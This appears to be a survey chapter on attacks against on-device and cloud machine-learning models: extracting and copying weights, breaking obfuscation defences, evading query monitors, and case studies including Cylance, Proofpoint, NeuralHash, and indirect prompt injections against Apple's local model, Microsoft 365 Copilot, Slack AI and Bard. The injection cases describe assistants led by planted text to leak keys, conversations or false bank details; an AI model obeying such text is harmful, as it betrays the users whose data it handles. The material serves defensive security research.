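The difficulty is that converting a model for phones removes details. REOM, the conversion tool mentioned earlier, translates the file through ONNX, a format that many frameworks share. The 2026 survey of phone models by Huang and colleagues also describes TIM, which recovers missing settings of individual operations and extracts the app's code for preparing inputs and reading outputs. Without that code, an altered photo may fail to fool the model because the app resizes it differently from the attacker's copy.

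### Attacks on extracted models

Before such tools were available, attackers could get approximate gradients from public models. *Robustness of on-device Models* (2021) showed why this often works. The researchers found 267 TFLite models in 101 apps, of which 182 were identical copies from Google's Mobile Vision software. Of the other 85, 61 percent were more than 80 percent similar in structure to a model on TensorFlow Hub, Google's public model collection.

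*Robustness of on-device Models* tested attacks on ten apps, using the public model that most resembled each app's own to alter images. All ten apps' models made errors, but only 23 percent of the altered images caused one. This was more than three times the success rate of attacks that did not use the matching public model. Apps were also more vulnerable the more closely their models resembled the public ones.

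*Smart App Attack* improved on this by using the extracted file to build a better surrogate. The attack has four steps:

- Compare the extracted model's layers with those of public models to find the one that the developer started from.
- Compare the weights to find which layers the developer left unchanged. In one example, 154 of 156 layers matched, which meant that the developer had retrained only the final classifier.
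- Retrain the public model in the same way to recognise a single class, such as stop signs, against everything else.
- Use this surrogate's gradients to alter images, and test them on the extracted model.

In controlled tests, Huang and Chen's attack had more than double the success rate of the 2021 attack. It also worked against the 38 of 53 Android apps mentioned earlier, which included apps that recognise skin cancer and traffic signs.

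The 38 apps are 72 percent of those tested. This percentage can't be applied to all apps with local models, because the researchers tested only apps whose models were adapted from public ones, as their method requires. The result suggests that developers' own training often changes a public model too little to protect it.

### Hiding the weights in software

Developers can make an extracted file less useful by hiding the model's structure or making the model depend on the app. The table gives results that Huang and colleagues collected from the papers proposing four such defences.

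| Defence | How it works | Reported effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelObfuscator | Renames and disguises layers and adds extra ones | Structural similarity to the original falls to 0.67 | About 20% more memory; 3 to 60 MB larger app |
| DynaMO | Changes weights so that the correct result appears only when paired operations run together | Share of weights extracted falls from 99% to 53% | 28% more memory |
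| MMGuard | Requires a key derived from the app's signature | Stolen copies give useless predictions | Start-up takes 449 ms longer on average; worked on 37 of 43 apps |
| NNSplitter | Keeps 0.002% of the weights in trusted hardware | Accuracy without those weights falls to 10% | Needs trusted hardware |

These defences are all limited because the phone must still compute the right answer for its legitimate user, so an attacker who runs the app can observe how the model computes it. A key check can also fail if the attacker changes the code that performs it. DynaMO's developers created it after discovering that ModelObfuscator was vulnerable to observation while the app ran.

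Slowing an attacker down may still be worthwhile. A developer who updates a model every month benefits from a defence that takes two months to break, as long as the new version differs enough from the old one. None of the effects in the table measures how long a defence takes to break.

### Shielding all or part of a model

Running the model inside a trusted execution environment offers stronger protection. TZ-LLM, which runs language models entirely in such an environment, took 5 to 28 percent longer than unprotected inference to produce the first token and 1 to 5 percent longer for later ones. Huang and colleagues attribute the limited use of such systems mainly to poor compatibility. Each system has to work with many model formats, software frameworks and chips, and phone platforms do not yet offer a widely adopted standard for this.

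The protected area has little memory and computes slowly, so many designs run only part of the model there. They disguise the weights, run the large matrix multiplications on the phone's ordinary graphics or neural processor, and then correct the results inside the protected area.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed in September 2026 that the disguises in seven published designs are all special cases of one formula:

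$$\widetilde{W} = (W + S + L)\,D\,\Pi$$

$W$ is the real table of weights. $S$ changes a small number of its entries, and $L$ adds low-rank noise, which has a simple structure. $D$ multiplies each column by a different number, and $\Pi$ shuffles the columns. Designers chose these four changes because they take little computation to undo. Disguising every weight with independent random noise would be much safer, but removing its effect would take as much computation as the original multiplication.

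Even after the disguise scales and shuffles the columns of weights, each column keeps roughly the same direction as its counterpart in the public model that the developer adapted. Suppose a column of the real weights is (3, 4), the disguise doubles it to (6, 8), and the corresponding public column is (3.1, 3.9). The cosine between (6, 8) and (3.1, 3.9) is 0.9996, so the attacker can match the two columns. Real columns have hundreds of entries, which makes accidental matches unlikely.

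Removing the noise takes more work. The protected area regularly replaces $L$, $D$ and $\Pi$ to make attacks harder, but each replacement gives the attacker another disguised version of the same weights. The Collapse attack uses these versions in three stages.

The attacker first works out which columns correspond between two versions by taking $k$ columns from each and counting the independent directions they contain together. If the noise in each version has rank $r$, the count is $k + 2r$ when both groups come from the same original columns, and $k + s + 2r$ when $s$ of the columns differ. With 32 columns and noise of rank 2, a full match gives a count of 36, and four differing columns give 40. The attacker swaps columns until the count falls to 36.

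The second stage combines four aligned versions to calculate the low-rank noise, then subtracts it. The third stage matches the columns to the public model, estimates the columns' original lengths and replaces the entries that $S$ probably changed. The attacker then trains the resulting model on at most 1 percent as much data as the developer used.

The researchers tested Collapse on ten combinations of model and task, with six kinds of disguise.

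| What the attacker starts from | Average accuracy of the copy (%) |
|---|---|
| Disguised weights, without the attack | 40 to 41 |
| The public model only | 63 |
| Disguised weights, after the attack | 90 to 91 |
| The real weights | 91 |

The disguises stopped a naive attacker, who would have done better to ignore the weights and train the public model, but they provided almost no protection against Collapse. One of them, ArrowCloak, was designed in 2025 to resist an earlier attack that also matched column directions.

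The study tested only classification tasks, on models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and most results come from a single run. Every model was an adapted version of a public one that the attacker could identify. Collapse would probably work less well against a company that trained its model from private starting weights, because the third stage would have nothing to match the columns to.

Zhou and colleagues propose a stronger disguise that mixes several columns together and several rows together. It reduced the average accuracy of the copies to 62 percent, about what an attacker could achieve with the public model alone. But they did not adapt Collapse to the new disguise before running it, and they do not claim that the disguise is secure in general. Their prototype also took 0.9 seconds to process one of the 12 blocks in BERT-Base, a small language model from 2018. ArrowCloak took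 about as long, and much of the time went on moving data between the protected area and the graphics processor.

### Proving that a model was stolen

Watermarking gives a model's owner a way to prove that someone stole it, but does not prevent the theft. The owner secretly changes the model so that it gives a chosen answer to images with a particular mark, such as a small square in one corner. If a competitor's app gives the same strange answer to marked images, it probably contains the stolen model.

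THEMIS, which worked on 327 of 403 apps, adds such watermarks to finished models. Its creators intend it for app stores, because many app developers lack the expertise to protect their own models. The tool converts the read-only model file into an editable one, calculates without any training which weights to change, and puts the model back into the app.

In tests by Huang and colleagues, the watermark worked for more than 80 percent of marked inputs, but it could reduce ordinary accuracy by up to 12.8 percent when information about the model's labels was missing. The researchers also warn that a thief could weaken the evidence by converting the model or changing how the app handles its inputs and outputs.

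Watermarking helps an owner when a competitor sells a stolen model, but not when someone keeps the model on a laptop to prepare adversarial inputs, because the owner never gets to query that copy.

### Copying a cloud model through its answers

An attacker who cannot get a cloud model's file can still calculate the weights of a simple model from its answers. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this on services from Amazon and BigML in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). Take a logistic regression, a model that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability $p$. Reversing the last step gives

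$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + b$$

The attacker knows $x$ and $p$, so each query gives one linear equation for the unknown weights $w$ and the constant $b$. A model with 64 inputs has 65 unknowns, so 65 suitable queries are enough to solve for them. The researchers used 650 queries to copy an Amazon model that sorted 64-pixel images of digits into ten classes. This took 70 seconds and cost less than 7 cents at Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction.

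The last layer of a large neural network nearly reduces to one set of linear equations, although the whole network does not. A language model ends by multiplying a list of $h$ internal numbers by a table of weights to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens and $h$ = 1,024, each answer has 50,000 scores that can vary in only 1,024 independent ways. An attacker who collects the scores for more than 1,024 prompts can count these independent ways to find $h$, then calculate the table, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

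Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this method on OpenAI's models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). The service returned only a few scores per query, but it let customers raise the scores of chosen tokens, so the researchers could raise each token's score in turn until the service returned it. They recovered the last layer of two older models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. They also found $h$ for GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their services in response.

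The attack recovered the weights of only one of the closed model's many layers, so the attacker still could not run a copy of the model or compute the gradients used to craft adversarial inputs. Most attempts to copy a whole cloud model therefore distil it, by training another model on its answers.

### Distillation campaigns reported in 2026

Providers described distillation on a much larger scale in February 2026. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

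The same month, Google's Threat Intelligence Group described a smaller campaign in its *AI Threat Tracker*. Someone had sent more than 100,000 prompts designed to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently to reproduce that reasoning in other languages. Google said it detected the campaign as it happened and took steps to protect the reasoning.

Both accounts come from companies with a commercial interest in stopping such copying, and outsiders cannot check the logs. Neither company said how much the attackers spent. As a rough guide, if each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens at $15 per million, the answers would cost about $480,000. This is far more than it costs to copy a model from a phone app, but little compared with the cost of developing a leading language model.

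These campaigns aimed to copy abilities such as reasoning and coding. The reports do not show that anyone used the resulting models to prepare adversarial inputs. But smaller copies can be used that way, as when researchers imitated Proofpoint's email filter in 2019.

### Query monitoring and ways around it

A cloud provider can look for customers whose queries do not resemble normal use. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) proposed measuring how far each new query is from a customer's earlier ones. These distances tend to follow a bell curve for ordinary inputs. Extraction attacks at the time generated artificial inputs at regular distances, which distorted the curve. PRADA detected every attack tested with no false alarms.

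The method works only if the defender can see an attacker's queries together and the queries look artificial. Distillation can instead use ordinary questions, as Angell and colleagues did, and spread them across many accounts. Accounts in the campaigns Anthropic reported averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each. A busy programmer could exceed that in normal work, so limiting each account's use would not have stopped the campaigns. One network Anthropic described ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers.

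The provider must therefore link accounts to detect extraction, for example by payment details, network addresses or similar prompts. Linking accounts takes time, and the attacker keeps everything collected before the provider acts. Anthropic said it detected MiniMax's campaign in progress. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

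Monitoring can also fail against query attacks that search for a single adversarial image. These attacks send many nearly identical images, so several defences compare each new image with stored ones and reject close matches. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (Feng, Hooda and colleagues, 2023) showed how to evade these defences. The attacker first learns from rejections how similar two images can be, then makes the queries just different enough to be accepted. Against recent defences, this raised the success rate of some attacks from almost 0 to almost 100 percent.

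The defences in that study may still force an attacker to make more queries, and a provider can block an account after repeated rejections. A local model has no such protections unless the developer builds them into the app, where the phone's owner could remove them.

### Exact weights and approximate copies

The two routes give attackers different things.

| | Taken from an app | Rebuilt through a cloud service |
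|---|---|---|
| Result | Usually the exact weights | A model that gives similar answers |
| Gradients | Those of the target, once the file is converted | Those of the copy, which may differ |
| Access needed | One download, and sometimes running the app | Hundreds of queries for a simple model, up to millions for a language model |
| Owner's chance to notice | Almost none | Depends on linking queries and accounts |
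| After an update | The new version arrives on the attacker's phone | The attacker has to collect new answers |

Exceptions include Collapse, which produces only a close copy of a local model, and the equation-solving method of Tramèr and colleagues, which gives the exact weights of a simple cloud model.

The difference between exact and approximate copies of a model matters most when an attacker needs to cause an error in few attempts. In the experiments on paired image classifiers, attacks through a quantized copy of the server model needed far fewer queries than attacks through a distilled copy. The provider made the distilled copy with its own training images, so an outsider who has only the service's answers might get a worse surrogate.

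The cloud attacker's main weakness is the need for continued access. The provider can close the attacker's accounts to stop the collection of new answers, and can change the model so that the existing copy gradually becomes less accurate. The owner of a local model cannot take back an extracted file. Researchers who extracted NeuralHash, Apple's image-matching model, from its operating system in 2021 could keep testing it without Apple's help or knowledge. An update to a local model protects users only if attacks prepared on the old model fail on the new one, and the attacker can check this on their own phone as soon as the update arrives.

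## Reports of attacks on deployed products

Someone who has extracted or imitated a model still has to fool the product built around it. The product may also use filters and additional detectors, and the company may fix weaknesses once it hears about them. Published reports of attacks on these products show how much these obstacles help, although most of the attackers were researchers.

### A malware detector on users' computers

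Cylance's antivirus product ran a neural network on each customer's computer to detect malicious programs. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), a blog post by the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber, describes a general way to get malware past the model.

The model file came with the product, so the researchers could study it on their own computer. Cylance had encrypted the file, but the researchers wrote a small program that used the product's code to load the model and score any file they chose. They later decrypted the data inside the model file to see how the network reached its scores.

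The product described each program with a list $x$ of 7,000 numbers and calculated the score roughly as

$$s = \phi\big(C\,\phi(B\,\phi(Ax))\big)$$

$A$, $B$ and $C$ are tables containing about 1.9 million weights in total. $A$ reduces the 7,000 numbers to 256, $B$ turns these into another 256, and $C$ combines them into one. Applying the nonlinear function $\phi$ at each step lets the network represent more than a weighted sum.

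Many of the 7,000 numbers depended on text stored in the program file, and anyone can add text to a file without changing what the program does. The researchers also found a short list of exceptions that Cylance had made for particular legitimate programs. They guessed that adding text from one of these programs would raise a malicious file's score, and it did. The score of one hacking tool rose from −852 to 999, on a scale from −1,000 (malicious) to 1,000 (harmless). The method worked on all ten of the month's most common kinds of malware and on 340 of 384 files in a larger sample.

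BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, disputed how general the method was, saying that it bypassed only one of the product's anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances. However, Skylight Cyber had run some of the altered programs on protected machines, and no other component stopped them. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public warning from a US vulnerability-reporting group, notes that the method succeeded 50 percent of the time in Cylance's own tests. Even that rate is high for a method that an unskilled attacker could apply to almost any program.

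BlackBerry added checks for tampering to the product, trained the network to detect when a few features dominated the score, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected these changes to stop the published method but thought similar methods were almost certainly still possible using the remaining features.

The repair also allows a rare comparison of local and cloud updates within one product. Cylance scored some files in the cloud, and BlackBerry fixed that service first. New software reached customers' computers a few days later. According to the CERT Coordination Center, Cylance released the patch on 21 July, three days after Skylight Cyber's post, and computers installed it automatically once they connected to the company's servers. But on 7 September Skylight Cyber reported that the method still worked on the home edition.

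Local detectors have probably become easier to study since then. SpecterOps' *Accelerating EDR Evasion with LLM-Driven Analysis* (2026) reports that language models can help testers work out and evade the local detection rules of five major security products.

### An email filter that gave away its scores

Proofpoint's spam filter ran on mail servers, so people sending email through it had no access to the model file. In *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, Pearce and Landers (2019) published code for imitating the filter using its scores instead of the file.

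They found the scores in email headers, the technical information that mail programs normally hide. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains that if an email went to an address that did not exist, and another mail system behind the filter rejected it, the notice returned to the sender could include the scores. An attacker could collect many emails with their scores and train a surrogate model to predict the scores of new emails.

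NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), the official record of the flaw, warns that attackers could use such a copy to write malicious emails that receive better scores. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, reports that the researchers used what they learned to get past the live system.

Proofpoint rated the flaw as low severity, at 3.7 out of 10. The copied score came from an intermediate step in spam detection. The product did not use it directly to block spam, and did not use it to detect malware. Most customers also had a newer spam filter that adjusts to each recipient in real time, so a copy trained on scores from one mailbox would be less accurate for another and would soon be out of date.

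Proofpoint advised customers to reject emails to unknown addresses before they reached the other mail system. Customers could also remove the scores from the headers. These changes stop attackers from collecting new scores, but they don't fix any weakness in the spam model or affect any copy of it that someone has already trained.

The Cylance and Proofpoint attacks both relied on numerical scores. Proofpoint's customers could stop giving out these scores. Cylance could have removed them from its logs, but the researchers could still have called the scoring code on their own computer. They could also read the exceptions in the model's data, whereas the researchers who attacked Proofpoint had to infer from examples what the filter scored favourably.

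### Apple's image-matching model

In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to detect known images of child sexual abuse among photos that users were about to upload to iCloud. A local model called NeuralHash would turn each photo into a short code, which the device would compare with an encrypted database of codes from known images.

Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, extracted the model from a Mac. It has two parts. A network with 1.8 million weights describes a photo as a list $z$ of 128 numbers. A table $B$ then turns these into 96 new numbers, $y = Bz$, and each becomes one bit of the code:

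$$h_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y_i > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With the weights, the researchers could compute how each pixel affected each of the 96 numbers. They used this for two kinds of attack.

In a collision attack, a harmless photo gets the code of an unrelated image. An attacker could send such photos to people to get them falsely reported, or flood the reviewers with false alarms. Struppek and colleagues gave each bit of the target code a sign $t_i$, which is +1 for a one and −1 for a zero, and changed the photo to reduce

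$$\frac{1}{96}\sum_{i=1}^{96}\max(0,\,-t_i y_i)$$

Only numbers with the wrong sign add to this sum, so it reaches zero when all the signs match. A penalty kept the altered photo similar to the original. The attack succeeded for 90.8 percent of 10,000 photos, after about 1,200 steps on average.

The target codes came from a stand-in database of 20,580 dog pictures, and each photo only had to match the code closest to its own. A real attacker would first have needed some of the codes in the actual database. Struppek and colleagues suggest that someone with illegal images could compute their codes and expect some to be in the database.

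An evasion attack alters an image that should match so that it gets a different code. Small edits across the whole image changed the code every time, usually within about five steps. The researchers counted a change in a single bit as a success, which would not be enough to evade a system that tolerated small differences between codes. But they also succeeded every time when they required half of the bits to change, and the images still looked similar to the originals.

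Some evasions required no access to the model. Ordinary geometric edits in image software changed between 5 and 37 percent of the hash bits on average, depending on the edit, while moderate compression changed only about 2 percent. Struppek and colleagues assume that Apple trained the network mainly on colour changes, which would explain why it coped better with those than with geometric ones. Running the same model on a server would have made collisions and nearly invisible evasions much harder to prepare, but would not have protected against the ordinary edits.

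If enough of a user's photos matched, Apple planned to compare reduced copies of them with the database again on its servers, using a different matching method that it kept secret. An attacker could not compute gradients for this method, so a harmless photo altered to fool NeuralHash would also have had to fool the server check by transfer. Struppek and colleagues tested only NeuralHash, so their 90.8 percent is not the rate at which the whole system would have falsely flagged photos. The server check would not have helped against evasion, because it covered only photos that the local model had already matched.

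Apple never launched the system. It postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022.

### Hidden instructions for Apple's language model

Apple's local language model is better protected than NeuralHash was. The operating system hides the weights and also uses two filters, according to RSAC's *Rotten Apples*, which relies on the researchers' own tests. One checks each request before it reaches the model, and the other checks the answer before the app receives it. If either finds unsafe content, the request fails.

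RSAC tested indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that an app gives the model. The attacker wants the model to abandon its task and produce text the attacker chose, such as a message telling the user to log in at a fraudulent site.

The researchers combined two methods. They took control of the model with a string that looks like gibberish to people but makes the model carry out whatever instruction comes with it. A computer search finds such strings, and an attacker can reuse the same one with different instructions. They got past the filters by disguising the forbidden text so that the filters did not recognise it but it still displayed normally on the screen.

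RSAC does not explain how it ran the search for Apple's model. Without the weights, the researchers could not compute the model's gradients, so the string may have transferred from another model or come from repeated queries. In either case, hiding the weights did not prevent the attack.

Each trial combined a randomly chosen task for the app, a paragraph from Wikipedia and an offensive sentence that the attacker wanted the model to produce. The researchers hid the attack in the Wikipedia text and sent everything to the model through the operating system, as an app would. The attack succeeded in 76 of 100 trials, so the true rate for this mix of prompts could plausibly be from 67 to 83 percent.

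An attack succeeds only if it passes the input filter, changes the model's answer and passes the output filter. If these three steps were independent and equally difficult, each would have to succeed about 91 percent of the time, since

$$0.91^3 \approx 0.75$$

On that assumption, none of the three barriers stopped more than about a tenth of the attacks that reached it.

The trials show that an attacker could control what the model wrote, but they did not involve stealing data from a real app. In its companion post, RSAC says that an attacker might have reached health data or family videos through apps that use the model, but this would depend on what each app let the model read and do. An app that only displays a summary exposes its user to a misleading message, but the risk is greater if the app lets the model send emails or change files.

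RSAC estimated that between 100,000 and more than 1 million people used apps that could be vulnerable. It based this on the number of App Store reviews, assuming that between 0.5 and 5 percent of customers write one. That assumption accounts for almost all of the tenfold range. For example, 5,000 reviews would mean between 100,000 and 1 million customers.

RSAC told Apple about the attack on 15 October 2025, and Apple released protections on 24 March 2026, 160 days later. Cylance responded much faster in its case, but it had to act quickly because Skylight Cyber had already published its method. RSAC does not describe the changes Apple made, so it is hard to judge whether they would stop a different disguise or only the one it reported.

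RSAC did not try the attack on any cloud model, including the larger Apple server models mentioned in SecurityWeek's *Apple Intelligence AI Guardrails Bypassed in New Attack*. The test therefore does not show whether a small local model is easier to attack than a large cloud model. A cloud service with the same filters might have missed the same disguise.

### A favourable test of the same model

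Nine months before Apple's fix, a different test found the local model comparatively safe. For *A First Look*, the security company CyCraft tested a beta version of the model on a MacBook in June 2025. It also tested several other small models, including GPT-4.1-nano, which runs on OpenAI's servers. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Model | Prompt injections blocked (%) | Jailbreak resistance (%) | Protection of secret instructions (%) |
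|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's local model, with filters | 70.4 | 99.5 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 69.5 | 95.7 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.5 | – | 58.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.1 | 92.9 | 44.1 |

In this direct comparison between a local and a cloud model, the local model did at least as well. The difference of 0.9 percentage points in prompt injection is negligible, about two of 196 attempts. The difference in jailbreaks is larger, but it is mostly due to Apple's filters, which blocked most of the attempts before the model answered. CyCraft gave full marks for every blocked request and did not measure how often the filters blocked harmless ones.

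CyCraft's and RSAC's results are also compatible, although attacks succeeded about 30 percent of the time in CyCraft's test and 76 percent in RSAC's. CyCraft took its prompts from public research collections, and in its injection test the user tried to override the developer's rules. RSAC designed an attack specifically to get past Apple's filters and hid it in a document. A fixed collection of prompts measures resistance to existing attacks, and can make a product look safer than it would be against an attacker who adapts.

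CyCraft saw some of this in a smaller test with an adaptive attacker. Another language model repeatedly rewrote 50 harmful requests in response to the answers from Apple's model. Thirteen of the 50 produced technical details that CyCraft thought an attacker could use. The successful prompts tended to present the request as research or a simulation. CyCraft did not run this test on the other models, so it doesn't help compare local and cloud models.

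Apple's documentation advises developers to put important safety rules in capital letters. Following this advice blocked 11 more of the 196 injections, raising the share blocked from 70.4 to 76.0 percent. CyCraft calls the gain significant, but a difference of this size could be partly due to chance.

### Local models that outsiders can use

People other than the device's owner can also use a local model. TrendAI's *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime* reports that Google's Chrome installs a 4.27-gigabyte model on suitable desktop computers without asking. According to the report, any website with a secure connection can then run the model without requesting permission, and Chrome neither shows that the model is in use nor limits the number of requests. This account comes from a security vendor describing another company's product, and it may be out of date because Chrome changes every few weeks.

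If the description is right, visiting a website is enough to give its owner black-box access to a model on the visitor's computer. That does not by itself expose the visitor's emails or files, because the model's only input is the prompt, which the website supplies. But the owner could use the visitor's battery and processor for their own work, or generate scam messages on the visitor's machine, where no cloud provider could see the prompts or close the account.

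Inference servers such as Ollama and vLLM can also expose a model to attackers. These programs let someone run a language model on their own computer and make it available to other software over a network. If the owner allows connections from the internet without a password, anyone who finds the address can query the model as if it were cloud-hosted, usually without the monitoring a commercial provider would have. They may also be able to reach any private documents or tools the owner has connected to the model.

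*ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the US research organisation MITRE still updates, describes criminals who stole customers' login details for cloud services and used them to run language models. The security company that discovered this estimated that misuse of a single model could cost a victim up to $46,000 a day. Misuse of an exposed local server would cost its owner far less, because its hardware limits how much work it can do.

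People who download models for local use also have to trust the files. MITRE records two models on the sharing site Hugging Face that contained malware the site's scanner had missed. Loading either one gave an attacker remote control of the computer, without any need to fool the model. Companies that download models to run on their own servers face the same danger.

Weights on servers can also leak if the storage is misconfigured. MITRE describes a search by Trend Micro that found more than 8,000 private stores of software open to the internet, some on companies' own machines and some at cloud providers. They contained 1,453 different AI models. About 70 percent of the stores also let outsiders change their contents, so an attacker could have replaced a model with an altered version.

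### Cloud assistants that read strangers' messages

Prompt injection works against cloud assistants in the same way as RSAC's attack. MITRE's catalogue includes a demonstration against Microsoft 365 Copilot by the security company Zenity in August 2024. Copilot ran on Microsoft's servers, and Zenity could not see its weights. But the researchers learned how it marked the different parts of its input and which search functions it could use by asking it questions.

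They then sent an email to someone at the target organisation. Copilot added received emails to the documents it searched. When the recipient later asked for a supplier's bank details, Copilot found the email and gave the attacker's account number, with a reference that made the answer look trustworthy. The recipient didn't need to read or open the email. Microsoft said it was investigating and would keep improving its protections.

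In the same month, the security company PromptArmor attacked Slack AI, the assistant in the workplace chat service Slack. The researchers posted instructions in a public channel. When another user asked the assistant a question, it retrieved the post along with a secret key from that user's private messages, and produced a link that would send the key to the attacker if the user clicked it.

Google's Bard had a similar weakness in 2023. A researcher shared a document containing hidden instructions, and Bard responded by displaying an image whose address contained the user's conversation. Loading the image sent the conversation to the researcher without the user clicking anything. Google fixed this, apparently by filtering what Bard could put in an address.

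Zenity also built a customer-service assistant with Microsoft's tools and used prompt injection to make it email out private customer records. Microsoft quickly fixed the weakness and Zenity's prompts stopped working, but MITRE warns that other prompts may still work. Like Apple after RSAC's report, Microsoft had to stop a whole class of attacks after seeing one example.

These cloud attacks could have done more damage than RSAC's test demonstrated, because the products let the assistants search private messages or send emails. A local assistant that could read the same messages and load web addresses could leak the messages in the same way. Running the model on the device keeps data from the provider, but it doesn't protect the data from an attacker whose instructions the assistant follows.

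Attackers can also target a cloud assistant through its desktop app. MITRE describes how researchers at Lumia copied login tokens from the memory of the desktop apps for Claude, Copilot and ChatGPT. With a token, an attacker could read a victim's conversations and insert new instructions into them. The attacker would already need access to the victim's computer, and Anthropic closed the vulnerability report for that reason.

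### Which attacks become public

Published attacks show that products can be broken, but they are weak evidence of how often attacks succeed. If researchers test 100 products, break 20 and write only about those, readers will see 20 successful attacks and none of the 80 failures. Researchers also choose well-known targets such as Apple and Microsoft, because a successful attack on them attracts more attention.

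MITRE labels eight of 12 consecutive cases in its catalogue, dated between 2022 and 2025, as exercises by researchers and the other four as incidents involving real attackers. The incidents are the stolen logins, the malware in model files, a set of altered phishing pages and a tool for defeating identity checks. Only the last two involve inputs made to deceive a model. All the prompt injections against cloud assistants among the 12 cases were exercises.

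Where a model runs affects which attacks researchers can study. They can examine a local product, such as antivirus software or a Mac, privately for months, so local products could have more published weaknesses than cloud services even if they were no easier to attack. Bug bounties, which pay researchers for reporting flaws, may partly narrow this gap for large cloud providers.

Where a model runs also affects who would notice a real attack. A cloud provider can search its logs, but it decides whether to publish what it finds. An attack on a local model may leave no record outside the victim's device. RSAC saw no evidence that anyone had exploited the weakness in Apple's model, but this is only weak evidence that no attacks took place, because RSAC could not generally see what happened on customers' devices.

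The phishing case is unusual because the evidence came from the logs of a commercial detector, which used several image classifiers to recognise fake login pages. Researchers at Norton found pages whose creators had restyled company names and blurred, cropped or stretched logos, apparently to fool the detector. These changes require neither gradients nor a copy of the model. The pages got past the classifier that recognises imitated brands, but other parts of the system still flagged them.

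ProKYC, a tool for defeating identity checks, produces forged documents and deepfake videos of a face. Its sellers offered it to criminals who wanted to open accounts with financial services. In an exercise, the identity-verification company iProov replaced the feed from a phone's camera with a deepfake video and passed a facial check under someone else's identity. Moving the recognition model to a server would not stop this attack, because the attacker controls the phone that supplies the video.
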